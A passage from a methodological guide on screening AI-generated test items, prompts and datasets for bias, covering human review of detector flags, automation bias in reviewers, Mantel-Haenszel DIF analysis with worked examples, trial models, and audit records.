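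*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company that makes AI-generated video ads reviews them. AI judges and people answer the same six questions about each ad, such as whether the product matches its catalogue photos and whether the script makes unsupported claims. People marked a script problem in 88 reviews. They would have skipped the script question in 60 of those reviews if they had answered it only when the AI judge found a problem, so the company has reviewers answer every question.

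### Sampling what the detector passed

The team can estimate how much the detector is missing by reviewing a random sample of the unflagged prompts. In the example, about 4.5% of the 806 unflagged prompts are faulty, so a sample of 100 should contain four or five faulty prompts and has less than a 1% chance of containing none.

If the reviewers find four faulty prompts in the sample, the best estimate for the whole unflagged pile is 32, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 to 80. Given the 14 correct flags, this puts the detector's recall between about 15% and 60%. Even 60% would be too low for most purposes, so this rough estimate is enough to show that the team has to act. To find the estimated 28 faulty prompts still unread, it could read the rest of the pile, or lower the detector's threshold and sample again. It is best to decide before sampling how many faulty prompts would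 require this, since a team close to its deadline may be tempted to call four a small number.

A sample with no problems is harder to interpret. If a share *p* of the pile is faulty, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no faulty prompts is about (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0. This "rule of three" gives an upper bound of 3% for a clean sample of 100, so up to 24 of the 806 prompts could still be faulty. A clean sample of 300 lowers the bound to 1%, or eight prompts. In a dataset of a million texts, that 1% bound means up to 10,000 could still be faulty.

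The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every fault in the sample. If they recognise only 60%, the bound becomes 3/(0.6 × *n*), or 5% for a clean sample of 100. It therefore makes sense to have at least two people read each sampled prompt. In the video ads that several people reviewed, 26 of the 29 product problems that the AI judge missed had been marked by only one reviewer, compared with 30 of the 260 it flagged. Some of these marks may have been mistakes, but others may identify faults that most people overlook unless something draws attention to them.

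The team should also shuffle the sampled prompts in with the flagged ones and hide the flags, because reviewers may read prompts less carefully if they know the detector has passed them.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in American food-benefit payments, illustrates the advantage of having reviewers check unflagged cases too. When reviewers checked only cases flagged by AI, 17 jurisdictions reached the target error rate with a weak detector and 21 with one that found every error it was designed to find. When reviewers also checked some unflagged cases in the ordinary way, 25 and 27 jurisdictions reached the target. But under this combined approach, nobody reviewed flagged cases a second time, so a reviewer's mistakes on them went uncaught.

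### Whether reviewers follow the machine

Showing reviewers the detector's flags as they read is convenient but can change their decisions. In the video-ad study, five reviewers checked 120 ads with the AI findings on screen. Two reviewers, one of them from the first group, later checked 60 of the same ads with the findings hidden. The majority in the first round marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes, while the reviewers in the second round averaged 26%. The reviewer who took part in both rounds marked it as wrong in 57% of scenes with the findings shown and 19% with them hidden.

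The reviews with findings took longer (a median of 4.1 minutes, against 2.9), but time doesn't seem to explain the gap. Reviewers who spent at least 4.1 minutes on an ad without findings still marked only 35% of scenes, while the first-round majority marked 65% on the same ads.

It is unclear how much of the increase came from real errors that people would otherwise have missed. Reviewers accepted 75% of the AI judge's findings about the product, but only 46% of its flags were right on separate scenes that people had labelled without seeing its output. Reviewers may have trusted the judge too much, although the ads in the main study probably had more faults, which would make more of the flags correct. They didn't accept everything, since they rejected 153 of 187 pronunciation flags. Flags may also help tired reviewers. One reviewer went from marking 25% of scenes to 12% over a session without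 findings, but the rate held steady on the same ads with findings. The study was not randomised, and it covered product errors rather than bias.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a more controlled test in which 410 crowdworkers chose themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, for quotes from community discussions about Covid-19. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Without suggestions from GPT-4, the overlap between these labels and GPT-4's was 40%. With suggestions, it rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the page displayed them. The crowdworkers worked no faster with suggestions, though they also had to answer an extra question about how useful the suggestions were.

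The suggestions changed the results as well as the labels. The theme of basing decisions on data appeared in 4 of 200 quotes without suggestions and in 19 with them. GPT-4 also looked more accurate when Schroeder and colleagues scored it against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, with an average F1 of 0.79, compared with 0.47 against labels from people who hadn't. A screening team that measures a detector's recall using reviewers who saw its flags will overestimate that recall in the same way.

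Even expert reviewers may be influenced by a model's suggestions. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators labelling topics in transcripts had an average agreement of 43.9% with a language model when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions.

Other evidence suggests that a model's suggestions don't strongly sway annotators. In *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), annotators labelled possible hate speech with and without hints from a model, and their agreement was almost the same (a kappa of 0.59 with hints and 0.57 without). Agreement should have risen more if the hints had pulled everyone strongly towards the same answers, but the researchers did not report whether the labels moved closer to the model's. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) found that annotators accepted about 70% of suggested labels and that this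 share stayed stable across rounds, so they don't seem to have grown more trusting.

Suggestions can also make people fairer. In *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026), 50 people judged disputes between customers and businesses. Those who worked alone tended to favour the more powerful party in several situations. Suggestions presented as AI advice reduced most of these biases, but strengthened one and introduced another. The researchers had written the suggestions from real moderators' judgements, so the advice was probably better than an ordinary detector's output.

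### When the machine is wrong

The greatest danger is that a detector makes a mistake with confidence. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked people to report illegal social media posts and choose the German legal provision that each post broke. One group of 150 saw a single provision highlighted by AI, with a short reason. Another group of 150 saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none highlighted.

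| | One highlighted answer | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 46% | 74% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 87% | 82% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The difference in the second row could be due to chance. Wrong AI suggestions did more harm when they were plausible near misses than when they had nothing to do with the post. This is a concern for fairness screening, where a detector may well flag the right sentence for the wrong reason.

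A wrong verdict can still mislead reviewers when it comes with an explanation. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that when people checking facts saw a wrong AI judgement with its evidence and reasoning, they did worse than without help. Showing them two outputs with opposing judgements seemed to reduce the effect. In a survey of 2,400 people for *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (2023), persuasive explanations could mislead readers about whether a text was hateful.

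A screening page could apply this by showing the relevant codebook entries, with the best arguments for and against each, instead of a red "biased" label. For the story about the boy with diabetes, it might show "the story dwells on the diagnosis" next to "the story shows a child living with an illness". None of the studies described here tested such a page on test questions or evaluation prompts, and the participants in the legal experiment were members of the public, not trained reviewers.

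### Judging before seeing the flags

If reviewers record a judgement before they see the detector's flag, the flag can't influence that judgement. Order matters even for ordinary opinions. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews affected people's ratings more when shown before the customer reviews than after them. The customer reviews had about the same effect in either position.

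People who make their own judgment before seeing advice may ignore good advice. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises earlier research in which judging first made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but also made experts less likely to use advice that was more accurate than their own judgment. One of the studies it cites found no difference in accuracy between judging before seeing the advice and judging after. Judging first therefore needs a further safeguard, such as a second reviewer for any flag that the first reviewer rejects.

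Saving reviewers' judgements from before and after they see the detector's flags lets a screening team measure how much the flags influence them. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) measured the influence of AI advice this way, by having participants make a prediction, see the advice and then make a final decision. If the team includes some prompts whose faults it already knows, it can also check whether the flags make reviewers more accurate. If reviewers change correct judgements to wrong ones as often as the reverse, the flags add work without improving accuracy.

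The design of the review form matters too. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to judge whether figures on greenhouse gas emissions, supposedly extracted by AI from company reports, were correct. Half of the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. This group missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so its overall accuracy was no lower.

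A form that requires a written reason for a flag but not for a pass has the same imbalance. Reasons are too useful to drop, so the team can ask for a short reason for both flags and passes, or collect all the verdicts in a block before asking for any reasons.

Beck and colleagues also found that people who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors, while a bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference. Participants caught 82% of spelling mistakes and other garbled values but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for a valid figure. Fairness faults are probably more like the second kind, since a reviewer has to understand the construct and the codebook to recognise them. Everyone in the experiment saw AI suggestions, so we can't tell from it how well people would have done alone.

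### Language models as extra reviewers

A team could also have a language model review each item alongside a person. Kim, Li and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR-AIG*, compared the two on 24 AI-written questions meant to test critical thinking in pupils aged about 12 to 14. The STAIR-AIG tool shows a reviewer each part of an item with measures such as sentence length and reading level. One human expert and four OpenAI models rated every item on a three-point scale, with the lowest rating for items to remove, the middle for items that needed revision, and the highest for items that were ready or nearly ready.

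| Reviewer | Discard | Revise | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 2 | 15 | 7 |
| GPT-4.5-preview | 0 | 7 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| o1-mini | 0 | 18 | 6 |
| o3-mini | 0 | 3 | 21 |

Three of the models were too lenient, as the researchers conclude, but o1-mini accepted one item fewer than the expert did. These totals don't show whether o1-mini and the expert rejected the same items. The models and the expert differed most clearly on the passages for the six fill-in-the-blank items. The expert gave four of these passages the lowest rating, which no model gave to any of them.

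Some of the expert's comments were about culture, for example that a concept "varies by culture and perspective" or that a passage showed something only in a positive light. According to the researchers, the models often overlooked such problems. But the study was about item quality in general, and the published part of the models' instructions mentions fairness once, then lists criteria such as clarity, relevance and plausible wrong answers, with nothing about culture. A newer model, or one given a fairness codebook, might do better.

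With only one expert, we also can't tell how much of the difference came from that person's strictness. A companion paper, Kim, Khalil and Shin's *Comparing Human and LLM Evaluations on AI-Generated Critical Thinking Items*, reports the same pattern on 18 multiple-choice items. Its figures match those for the multiple-choice items in the first study, so it appears to use the same data and adds no independent support.

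Until better evidence exists, using a model to add flags is safer than using it to exempt items from human review. An extra flag takes a reviewer a few minutes to check, but if reviewers had read only the items o3-mini flagged, they would have seen three of the 24.

### What software removes before anyone reads

AI can write far more items than experts can read, so software often chooses which ones reach them. Brooks (2026), in *What Reaches Expert Review?*, tested how much that choice depends on technical settings. In the August 2026 study, two language models wrote 32,000 statements for a personality questionnaire, covering 20 attributes such as being curious or disciplined. The software then worked in four steps:

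1. It converted each statement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It removed statements that were redundant or did not fit stably into a group with others.
3. It ranked the rest by how much closer they were to the intended attribute than to any other.
4. It chose two statements for each attribute, making a form of 40 for experts to review, plus 40 alternates.

Brooks ran the process with five models for the first step. Forms built from the same statements but with different text representations shared a median of only 6 of their 40 statements. Yet every form that could be compared had two statements for each attribute, so a coverage report would not have revealed the difference.

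Changing one later rule had a smaller effect. The software used two statistical methods to decide which statements to keep. Keeping only the statements that both methods selected, instead of those that either selected, cut the eligible pool by 35%, but the resulting forms still shared a median of 29 of 40 statements.

The figure of six is less alarming than it looks because each form came from a pool of 8,000 statements, so a small change in ranking could replace a statement with one that was just as good, or even a close paraphrase. No experts judged the forms, and nobody answered the questionnaire. The software screened for personality content and repetition, not bias, so the study doesn't show that unfair items would get through.

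It does show that a team can't assume the software selects material for reviewers neutrally. If the software tends to discard items about one group or region, even careful reviewers won't notice, because what they read will look complete. The team should therefore take its random sample from everything the software left out, including items it dropped as redundant or low quality.

### Settling disagreements

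When a detector and a reviewer, or two reviewers, disagree about an item, someone has to decide what to do with it. Fixed rules can settle the simple cases. Under the rules for the video ads, an ad is rejected if it shows a wrong product in any scene or has problems in two categories, sent for editing if it has a problem in one category, and passed if it has none. A person can overrule the result, and would need to do so often, because by the majority's marks the product rule alone would have rejected 117 of the 120 ads. A team should test its rules on a small batch before adopting them.

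Fairness disputes often turn on facts or purposes that a fixed rule can't anticipate. A team could settle them in this order:

1. Check whether one reviewer knows something the others don't, such as the stigma attached to a phrase. If so, tell the others and let them judge again.
2. Look for a codebook entry that answers the question, and apply it.
3. If there isn't one, give the item, its construct or purpose, and the best reason on each side to a third person who doesn't know how anyone voted.
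4. If that person is also unsure, choose the mistake that would do less harm.
5. Add the decision to the codebook.

The outcome of the fourth step depends on the material. A school test can usually do without one doubtful question, so its makers should replace it. Deleting every doubtful comment about a small group from a dataset could leave too few comments about that group, so it may be better to keep the doubtful ones along with their individual labels.

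For example, a detector might flag the earlier prompt about why older workers are "so bad with computers", and two reviewers might disagree about whether to keep it. Their disagreement is about the prompt's purpose. The team should keep the prompt and label it as a false-premise test if the set is meant to test false premises, but rewrite or remove it if the set is meant to contain ordinary office questions.

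### When to screen again

Any change to the material can introduce a new fault. For example, repairing one CrowS-Pairs item produced the odd phrase "a straight wedding". The decision determines what needs to be checked again.

| Decision | Example | What to screen again |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | A question about a car's average speed | Nothing, unless the rules or the intended use change |
| Edit | The diabetes story now starts a year after the diagnosis | The whole story and its questions |
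| Relabel | A harmless comment loses its "hateful" label | Label rates for the group it concerns |
| Rebalance | The team adds 200 comments about disabled people | Each new comment, then the counts for the whole set |
| Remove | A sentence pair contains no real stereotype | Counts for the groups that remain |

After an edit, the ad company discards the AI findings on the old version and reviews the new one as a new ad. A fairness team could make an exception for a corrected comma, but not for a new name, number, picture or answer option, because any of these could change who finds the item difficult or insulting.

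Neither the person who made an edit nor the detector that prompted it should be the only one to check it. Agarwaal and colleagues describe an earlier batch of 410 ads in which an AI judge flagged 134 scripts for problems such as unsupported claims, and a language model rewrote the lines at fault. The judge then passed 129 of the 134 rewritten scripts. Two human annotators found 78% of those 129 free of problems, and after they settled the doubtful cases, seven scripts still had a fault that the judge had missed. The risk of missing a fault is greater with a weaker detector. If a writer keeps rewording a prompt until a detector with 27% recall stops flagging it, the bias may remain in words the detector doesn't recognise.

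Unchanged material sometimes needs to be screened again too. If a reading test written for American schools is used in India, the new test takers may not know what a yard sale is. When a team adds an entry to its codebook, it should search everything it accepted before the addition. When it replaces its detector, it can run the old and new versions on the same material and have people read the items on which the results differ, along with a random sample of those that both versions passed.

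## Checking screening decisions against trial results

Fairness reviewers judge a test question before anyone has answered it, so their verdict is a prediction. Test makers can check it by giving the question to test takers and comparing how equally able people from different groups answer it. Developers of AI systems can similarly check a dataset by training a model on it and counting the model's errors for each group.

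### Field testing

Test makers field test a new item by putting it in a live test without counting the answers towards anyone's score. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025) describes this process in a school testing programme that covers 20 US states and territories. Each test has 20 to 35 scored items and up to ten unscored ones. A computer picks the scored items to suit each pupil's ability but assigns the new ones at random, so both strong and weak pupils answer them.

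Raymond, Southwick and Zhang (2021) describe a similar process for the American bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers. People who did not write the items check them for sensitivity problems before the field test. Afterwards, item writers, editors and statisticians meet to discuss any item with suspicious results.

Trial conditions should match the real test as closely as possible. Plake (1995) warns in *Differential Item Functioning In Licensure Tests* that pilot results may not carry over if the conditions differ.

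A field test includes only items that reviewers approved, so its results can reveal problems the reviewers missed but not items they removed needlessly. A test maker could learn something about needless removals by field testing a few items that reviewers had rejected for an unfamiliar word, but it should not do this with demeaning items.

### The Mantel-Haenszel statistic

The usual check for differential item functioning (DIF) compares two groups. The reference group is normally the majority, or the group that may have an advantage, and the focal group is the one that may be at a disadvantage. The analyst sorts everyone into ability levels, usually by total score, and counts right and wrong answers to the item at each level. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio, α, combines the levels:

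α = Σ (reference right × focal wrong / N) / Σ (reference wrong × focal right / N)

Here N is the number of people at a level, and Σ means adding up the results for all levels. If α is 1, equally able people in the two groups have the same odds of answering correctly. If it is above 1, the item favours the reference group. Test makers usually convert α to another scale, called MH D-DIF, on which 0 means no difference and a negative number means that the item favours the reference group:

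MH D-DIF = −2.35 × ln(α)

They then put the item into one of three categories, ignoring the minus sign.

| Category | Rule |
|---|---|
| A, negligible | Below 1, or not significantly different from 0 |
| B, intermediate | At least 1 and significantly different from 0, but not in category C |
| C, large | At least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1 |

Suppose 400 people answer an item, with 100 from each group at each of two ability levels.

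| Ability level | Reference right | Reference wrong | Focal right | Focal wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 50 | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| Higher | 80 | 20 | 70 | 30 |

α = (50 × 60 / 200 + 80 × 30 / 200) / (50 × 40 / 200 + 20 × 70 / 200) = 27 / 17 ≈ 1.59

MH D-DIF = −2.35 × ln(1.59) ≈ −1.09

The standard error is about 0.51, so the result is 2.1 standard errors from zero, just enough for significance at the usual 5% level. The item has intermediate (category B) DIF. A real analysis would use more levels (Maeda and Lu used ten) because people within a broad level can still differ in ability.

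Smaller test makers often skip this step. *Checking Equity*, a tutorial for people who write biology tests, reports that none of the 22 articles it examined on tests of biological concepts had used DIF analysis to check for biased items.

### What matching on the total score can hide

The total score is a convenient measure of ability, but it includes the items being checked for bias. If every question in a mathematics test uses needlessly difficult English, pupils who are still learning English lose marks throughout, and their totals fall. The analysis then matches them with native speakers who are weaker at mathematics, and may find no DIF in any item. DIF analysis can show that an item is unusually hard for a group compared with the rest of the test, but not that the whole test is too hard for that group.

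An independent measure of the same ability would solve this problem, but Plake points out that one is almost never available, and that if it were, the test would probably be unnecessary.

ETS's *dif primer* describes a partial remedy, which is to run the analysis, remove the items with high DIF from the matching score, and run it again. Plake objected in 1995 that a score based on fewer items is less reliable, and wrote that the remedy was not accepted practice. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that it helps when most of the DIF favours the same group but can make detection worse when the DIF is balanced between groups. Zwick recommends it when nobody knows which pattern to expect. It doesn't work when every item in a test has the same fault, because no items without the fault would remain to match on.

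The Mantel-Haenszel statistic can also miss DIF that changes direction between ability levels. In the example above, suppose that at the higher level 70 people in the reference group and 80 in the focal group had answered correctly. The item would then favour the reference group by ten percentage points among weaker test takers and the focal group by ten points among stronger ones. These differences would cancel out, giving an α of 1 and an MH D-DIF of 0.

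Logistic regression can detect this pattern. It models the log of the odds of a correct answer:

ln(odds) = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × group + b₃ × score × group

If b₃ is zero, one group has the same advantage at every score, and b₂ measures it. Otherwise, the advantage changes with the score. *Checking Equity* recommends this method for a closer look at how an item works.

### Small groups and chance results

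If the example had only 50 people from each group at each level, with the same percentages of right answers, MH D-DIF would still be −1.09, but the standard error would rise to 0.72. The result would no longer be significant, and the item would move to category A ("negligible"). An item can therefore get this label either because the difference is small or because too few people took it, so a test maker should report the group sizes along with the category.

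According to *Differential Item Functioning DIF Sample Size Nomogram* (Linacre, 2013), DIF has to reach 0.4 logits to be significant with 100 people in the focal group and 1,000 in the reference group. A logit is the unit of ln(α), so 0.4 logits corresponds to an MH D-DIF of about 0.94. An item whose true DIF was exactly that size would reach significance only about half the time. According to a 1992 simulation study cited in *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, from the testing company ACT, samples of 200 are acceptable only if severe DIF is the concern.

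Category C is even harder to reach. In the worked example, an estimate must exceed about 1.85 to be significantly greater than 1, and an item with a true DIF of 1.5 has only about a one in four chance of that. Larger samples help, but the estimate for such an item will still fall below the 1.5 cut-off about half the time. Zwick found that the rule for category C often has low detection rates even in large samples.

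Some groups have too few answers for most items to be checked. Maeda and Lu excluded any item that fewer than 100 people from either group had answered. Only 4,682 of their 42,180 items (11%) had enough answers from Native American and Alaska Native pupils. A programme with the same minimum would have no DIF result for these pupils on the other 89%, and readers could easily miss this if the report listed only flagged items.

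Test makers can merge small groups, but the result may be misleading. Raymond and colleagues give the example of combining people from Japan, China and the Philippines. An item might be harder for one of these groups and easier for another, yet show no DIF when the three are combined. Combining results from several rounds of testing avoids this problem, and Zwick suggests that better rules for doing so would make DIF analysis possible in more situations.

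Running many comparisons causes the opposite problem, false flags. If a test maker checks 60 unbiased items for eight pairs of groups, about 24 of the 480 comparisons will be significant at the 5% level by chance. With groups as small as those in the worked example, nearly all of the 24 would also reach an MH D-DIF of 1 and go into category B. With thousands of people in each group, chance differences are rarely that large. *Checking Equity* recommends the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of flags that are false, but a stricter test also makes real DIF in small groups harder to find.

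### DIF without bias

DIF means that an item measures something besides the ability people were matched on. Whether that makes the item unfair depends on what the test is supposed to measure.

In a biology test for admission to medical school in the Czech Republic, women did better than equally able men on a question about childhood illnesses. According to *Checking Equity*, experts attributed this to Czech women spending more time with children. The statistics can't determine whether the question should be kept. The faculty kept it because doctors need to know about childhood illnesses. That is reasonable, but one could object that applicants will learn about them in medical school, and that the question partly rewards experience of looking after children.

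Plake gives the example of a licensing test for a profession with several specialties. People trained in one specialty should do better on questions about that specialty than others with the same total score, so a good test will show differential item functioning (DIF) between specialties.

A mathematics question about tipping a waiter may be unfair to pupils who can calculate a percentage but know "tip" only as the end of an object. The test maker can explain the word or use a different setting without changing the mathematics.

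### Whether judges can predict or explain DIF

Hambleton and Rodgers report that some researchers think judges can assess whether an item is fair but cannot detect bias, which in their usage requires a difference in performance. Grand and colleagues found that insensitive items showed no differential item functioning (DIF) between men and women, which fits this view. Engelhard and colleagues found that trained reviewers were highly accurate, but this doesn't contradict the view, because they scored the reviewers against known flaws, not against test takers' answers.

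Some barriers are easy to predict. In one of Hambleton and Rodgers's examples, pupils compare the weights of several objects, including a football, which girls are less likely to have handled. A much less predictable barrier appeared in an item where pupils had to choose the object whose name began with the same sound as "hand". The correct answer was "heart", but Black pupils chose "car" more often than others did, because "hog" was slang for a car. They had understood the question and heard the sound correctly. A reviewer who didn't know the slang would probably have passed the item, and even DIF analysis would only have shown that something was wrong, while the particular wrong answer the pupils chose was a clue to the cause.

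DIF can also follow patterns that have little to do with an item's subject. The ACT report describes several studies that compared Black and White test takers of the same overall ability. Easier items tended to favour Black test takers and harder items tended to favour White test takers, and this pattern appeared with different statistical methods. Someone reading the items one at a time for offensive or unfamiliar content would be unlikely to notice it.

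Chance also limits agreement. In Maeda and Lu's data, about 6% of items had DIF of at least 1 between girls and boys, in either direction. A judge who picked 100 of 1,000 items at random would find about six of the 60 with DIF that large. A study of judges should compare their success with that figure. Even an excellent judge would not find all 60, since some reached the threshold only by chance.

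Explaining DIF after it has been found isn't easy either. Maeda and Lu write that reviews of flagged items often give confusing or inconclusive results. Reviewers who know an item has DIF may come up with an explanation that is plausible but wrong. A test maker can guard against this by mixing flagged items with an equal number of unflagged ones and asking reviewers which are which. If the reviewers do no better than chance, their explanations deserve little trust.

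Reviewers may do better when they have something specific to compare. Gierl, Rogers and Klinger (1999), in *Using Statistical and Judgmental Reviews*, studied English- and French-speaking pupils who took versions of the same school tests in mathematics and social studies. The researchers flagged items with three statistical methods and then examined what the flags meant. A reviewer of a translated test can compare the two versions and look for a word that is harder in one language.

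Interviewing test takers can also help. *Checking Equity* cites a study in which pupils who had got mathematics items wrong could answer them correctly in interviews. One example involved the word "tip".

### Predicting DIF from an item's text

Before building their detector for rejected items, which missed most of those with bias problems, Maeda and Lu tried to predict differential item functioning (DIF) itself. They fine-tuned DeBERTa on about 80% of the items, used 10% to decide when to stop training, and tested it on the remaining 10%. They did this separately for eight pairs of groups.

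| Focal and reference groups | Items | Focal pupils per item | Variance in DIF explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls and boys | 42,176 | 1,323 | 32% |
| Asian and White | 34,515 | 253 | 20% |
| Hispanic and White | 41,695 | 1,014 | 16% |
| Low-income and other pupils | 42,175 | 1,404 | 12% |
| Black and White | 32,617 | 244 | 11% |
| Disabled and other pupils | 35,049 | 324 | 11% |
| English learners and other pupils | 27,089 | 438 | 8% |
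| Native American and White | 4,682 | 166 | 4% |

These percentages can't reach 100, because some of the variation in measured DIF is random error. For girls and boys, random error probably accounts for about a quarter of it. For Native American pupils, the average standard error was larger than the spread of the DIF values, so there may have been little real variation to predict. The approach worked worst for the smallest group, although Maeda and Lu hope it will help with groups too small for ordinary DIF analysis.

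Sample size doesn't fully explain why the model predicted DIF better for some comparisons than for others. The comparison between Hispanic and White pupils had nearly as many pupils per item as the one between girls and boys, and a similar spread of DIF values, but the model explained only half as much of the variation.

The researchers then used SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction by changing the text and observing the effect. Words such as "narrator", "summarize" and "feelings" were associated with items that favoured girls, while "growth", "decay" and "rounded" were associated with items that favoured boys. Most of the words that contributed most seemed to reflect skills the test was designed to cover.

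Maeda and Lu's explanation is that if girls write better than boys with the same overall English score, they must do slightly worse on the other items. There are fewer writing items, so the difference is concentrated in them and those items get flagged. An editor who removed "summarize" to reduce DIF would remove part of what the test is meant to measure.

The names John, Karen and Aaron were more suspicious, because they tended to appear in items that favoured White pupils and a name is rarely part of the construct. However, names mostly appear in stories and word problems, so the cause could be the type of question. The researchers warn that their method shows only correlations, and that deleting a word associated with DIF may leave the DIF unchanged. Some of the words, such as "a" and "is", look like noise.

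The model has two other weaknesses as a screen for bias. Its input left out the reading or listening passages that accompany 37% of the items, and its training data contained only items written under strict fairness guidelines. Maeda and Lu say it might therefore miss blatant bias in AI-written items that a person would notice at once. For now it is better suited to highlighting words for reviewers than to replacing field tests.

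### Simulated test takers

A language model can answer a questionnaire thousands of times while posing as different kinds of people. If its answers matched those of real people, test makers could check for differential item functioning (DIF) without a field test, even for very small groups.

*Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas*, a conference paper from April 2026, describes a test in which GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini and Claude answered the CES-D, a questionnaire about symptoms of depression, as people with different demographic characteristics. The answers showed differential item functioning (DIF) between simulated men and women, but the patterns differed from those in human data. Further analysis suggested that the apparent bias in particular items may have come more from sampling variation than from the items' wording.

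GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 are old models, and newer ones might imitate people better. A questionnaire about feelings also differs from a test with right answers, where the model would have to make the same mistakes as a particular group of pupils. A model asked to answer as a woman may draw on stereotypes about women, which would be a serious flaw in a check for bias.

Large numbers of simulated answers can give a false sense of precision. Ten thousand answers from one model make the standard error very small, but they contain no new information about real people. A test maker could use the results to choose items for closer reading, but not to clear an item or to assign it to a differential item functioning (DIF) category.

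### Trial models for datasets

The nearest equivalent of a field test for a dataset is to train a trial model on it and compare the model's errors by group. A developer could do this in four steps:

1. Set aside some of the data for testing, keeping all records from the same person on the same side of the split.
2. Train a model on the rest.
3. For each group, calculate how often the model wrongly gives a positive label and how often it misses a correct one.
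4. Change the part of the data that seems to be at fault, train the model again, and see whether the gap shrinks.

The third step differs from comparing label rates because it compares records with the same correct label, much as DIF analysis compares people with the same ability. Suppose a developer trains a filter for hateful comments and tests it on 2,000 comments. These are invented results:

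| Comments | Harmless, wrongly flagged | Hateful, missed |
|---|---|---|
| Mention a religion | 48 of 160 (30%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Do not mention a religion | 75 of 1,500 (5%) | 60 of 300 (20%) |

Overall accuracy is 90%, but the filter wrongly flags harmless comments six times as often if they mention a religion. The miss rates look equal, but the test included only 40 hateful comments about religion, so the true miss rate for those could be anywhere from about 10% to 35%. The developer might add harmless comments about religion to the training data and retrain the filter. If the share of these comments wrongly flagged then falls sharply from 30%, a shortage of them in the training data was probably part of the cause.

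By inspection alone, the developer could have counted how many comments mention a religion and how many of those are labeled "hateful", but could not have determined whether a model would rely on that association or learn to use the rest of the sentence. A trial can also reveal the combined effect of several columns or words that each look harmless alone. Sometimes it will show that an imbalance matters little, because what the model learns from one group works equally well for another.

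The test labels have to be trustworthy. If annotators wrongly marked harmless comments in one dialect as toxic, and the test comments come from the same dataset, a model that repeats the mistake will appear accurate. Careful reviewers should therefore relabel the test comments without seeing the original labels.

A trial's result depends on the model as well as the data. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues described earlier, one change to the training method raised false positives on tweets with inoffensive identity terms, and another lowered them. A simple word-counting model may also flag "I am a gay man" when a larger model trained on the same comments would not.

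The random seed used in training can also affect results. Maeda and Lu trained their DIF model twice with different seeds and got almost the same overall accuracy, but the two runs' word scores correlated at only 0.60. A gap between groups could similarly change from one run to the next while overall accuracy stayed the same.

A developer should therefore train at least two kinds of model, several times each. If the gap appears in every kind, the data are the most likely cause, but if it appears in only one, changing the model may be enough. One kind should resemble the system the developer plans to build. For a very large language model, that usually means a much smaller version trained on a sample of the data, which may behave differently. People who publish a dataset can't know which models others will train on it, so a trial that finds no gap is weaker evidence for them than for a developer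 who knows what the data are for.

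## Recording the screen so that an auditor can check it

Suppose a developer releases 900 prompts and says that reviewers checked them for bias. The reviewers may have read 1,000 prompts and removed 100 for good reasons, or they may have read only the 100 that a detector flagged. The released set would look the same either way, so an outsider needs the developer's audit record to tell which happened.

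### What the record must hold

A record is good enough if an outsider can use it to repeat the screen or challenge a single decision. Part of it describes the screen as a whole:

- the exact version of the material, before and after screening
- the criteria, including the construct or purpose and the date of the codebook
- the detector's version, instructions and threshold
- the detector's error rates for each group, with the number of items behind each rate
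- the reviewers' qualifications and training
- the denominator, which is the number of pieces the team screened, including those without a flag

The rest describes each piece: every flag and its reason, each reviewer's verdicts, the disposition, and any override of a flag or verdict.

The number of prompts screened is easy to leave out of the record. Without it, an auditor who reads that reviewers removed 14 biased prompts can't tell whether that was 14 out of 50 or 14 out of 50,000.

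The detector's exact version matters most when the detector is a language model that another company runs. The company may update the model without changing its name, or withdraw it, so an auditor two years later may be unable to run the old version. The team should save the detector's scores as well as its settings.

To record which version of the material it screened, the team can store a fingerprint of each file, a short code that a program computes from the file's contents. The code changes if anyone alters a single character.

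### A sample record for one prompt

The record below is invented. It concerns the earlier prompt about older workers, which the developer had put in a set of ordinary office questions.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | No. 417, opened 9 November 2026 |
| Prompt | "Why are older workers so bad with computers?" |
| Set | Office questions, version 1.3, with file fingerprint |
| Purpose | To test a chatbot on ordinary questions from staff |
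| Criteria | Codebook 2.1 (1 October 2026), entry 14: the question assumes a stereotype |
| Detector | Language model with instructions, exact versions on file; threshold 0.50 since 2 October |
| Detector's flag | Score 0.83; "assumes older workers lack skill"; suggests removal |
| Detector's error rates, all prompts | Caught 60 of 100 faulty prompts, wrongly flagged 30 of 300 acceptable ones |
| Detector's error rates, prompts about age | Caught 12 of 30, wrongly flagged 12 of 60 |
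| Reviewer R07 | Six years in IT support, trained on codebook 2.1. Before seeing the flag: accept ("staff do ask this"). After: accept |
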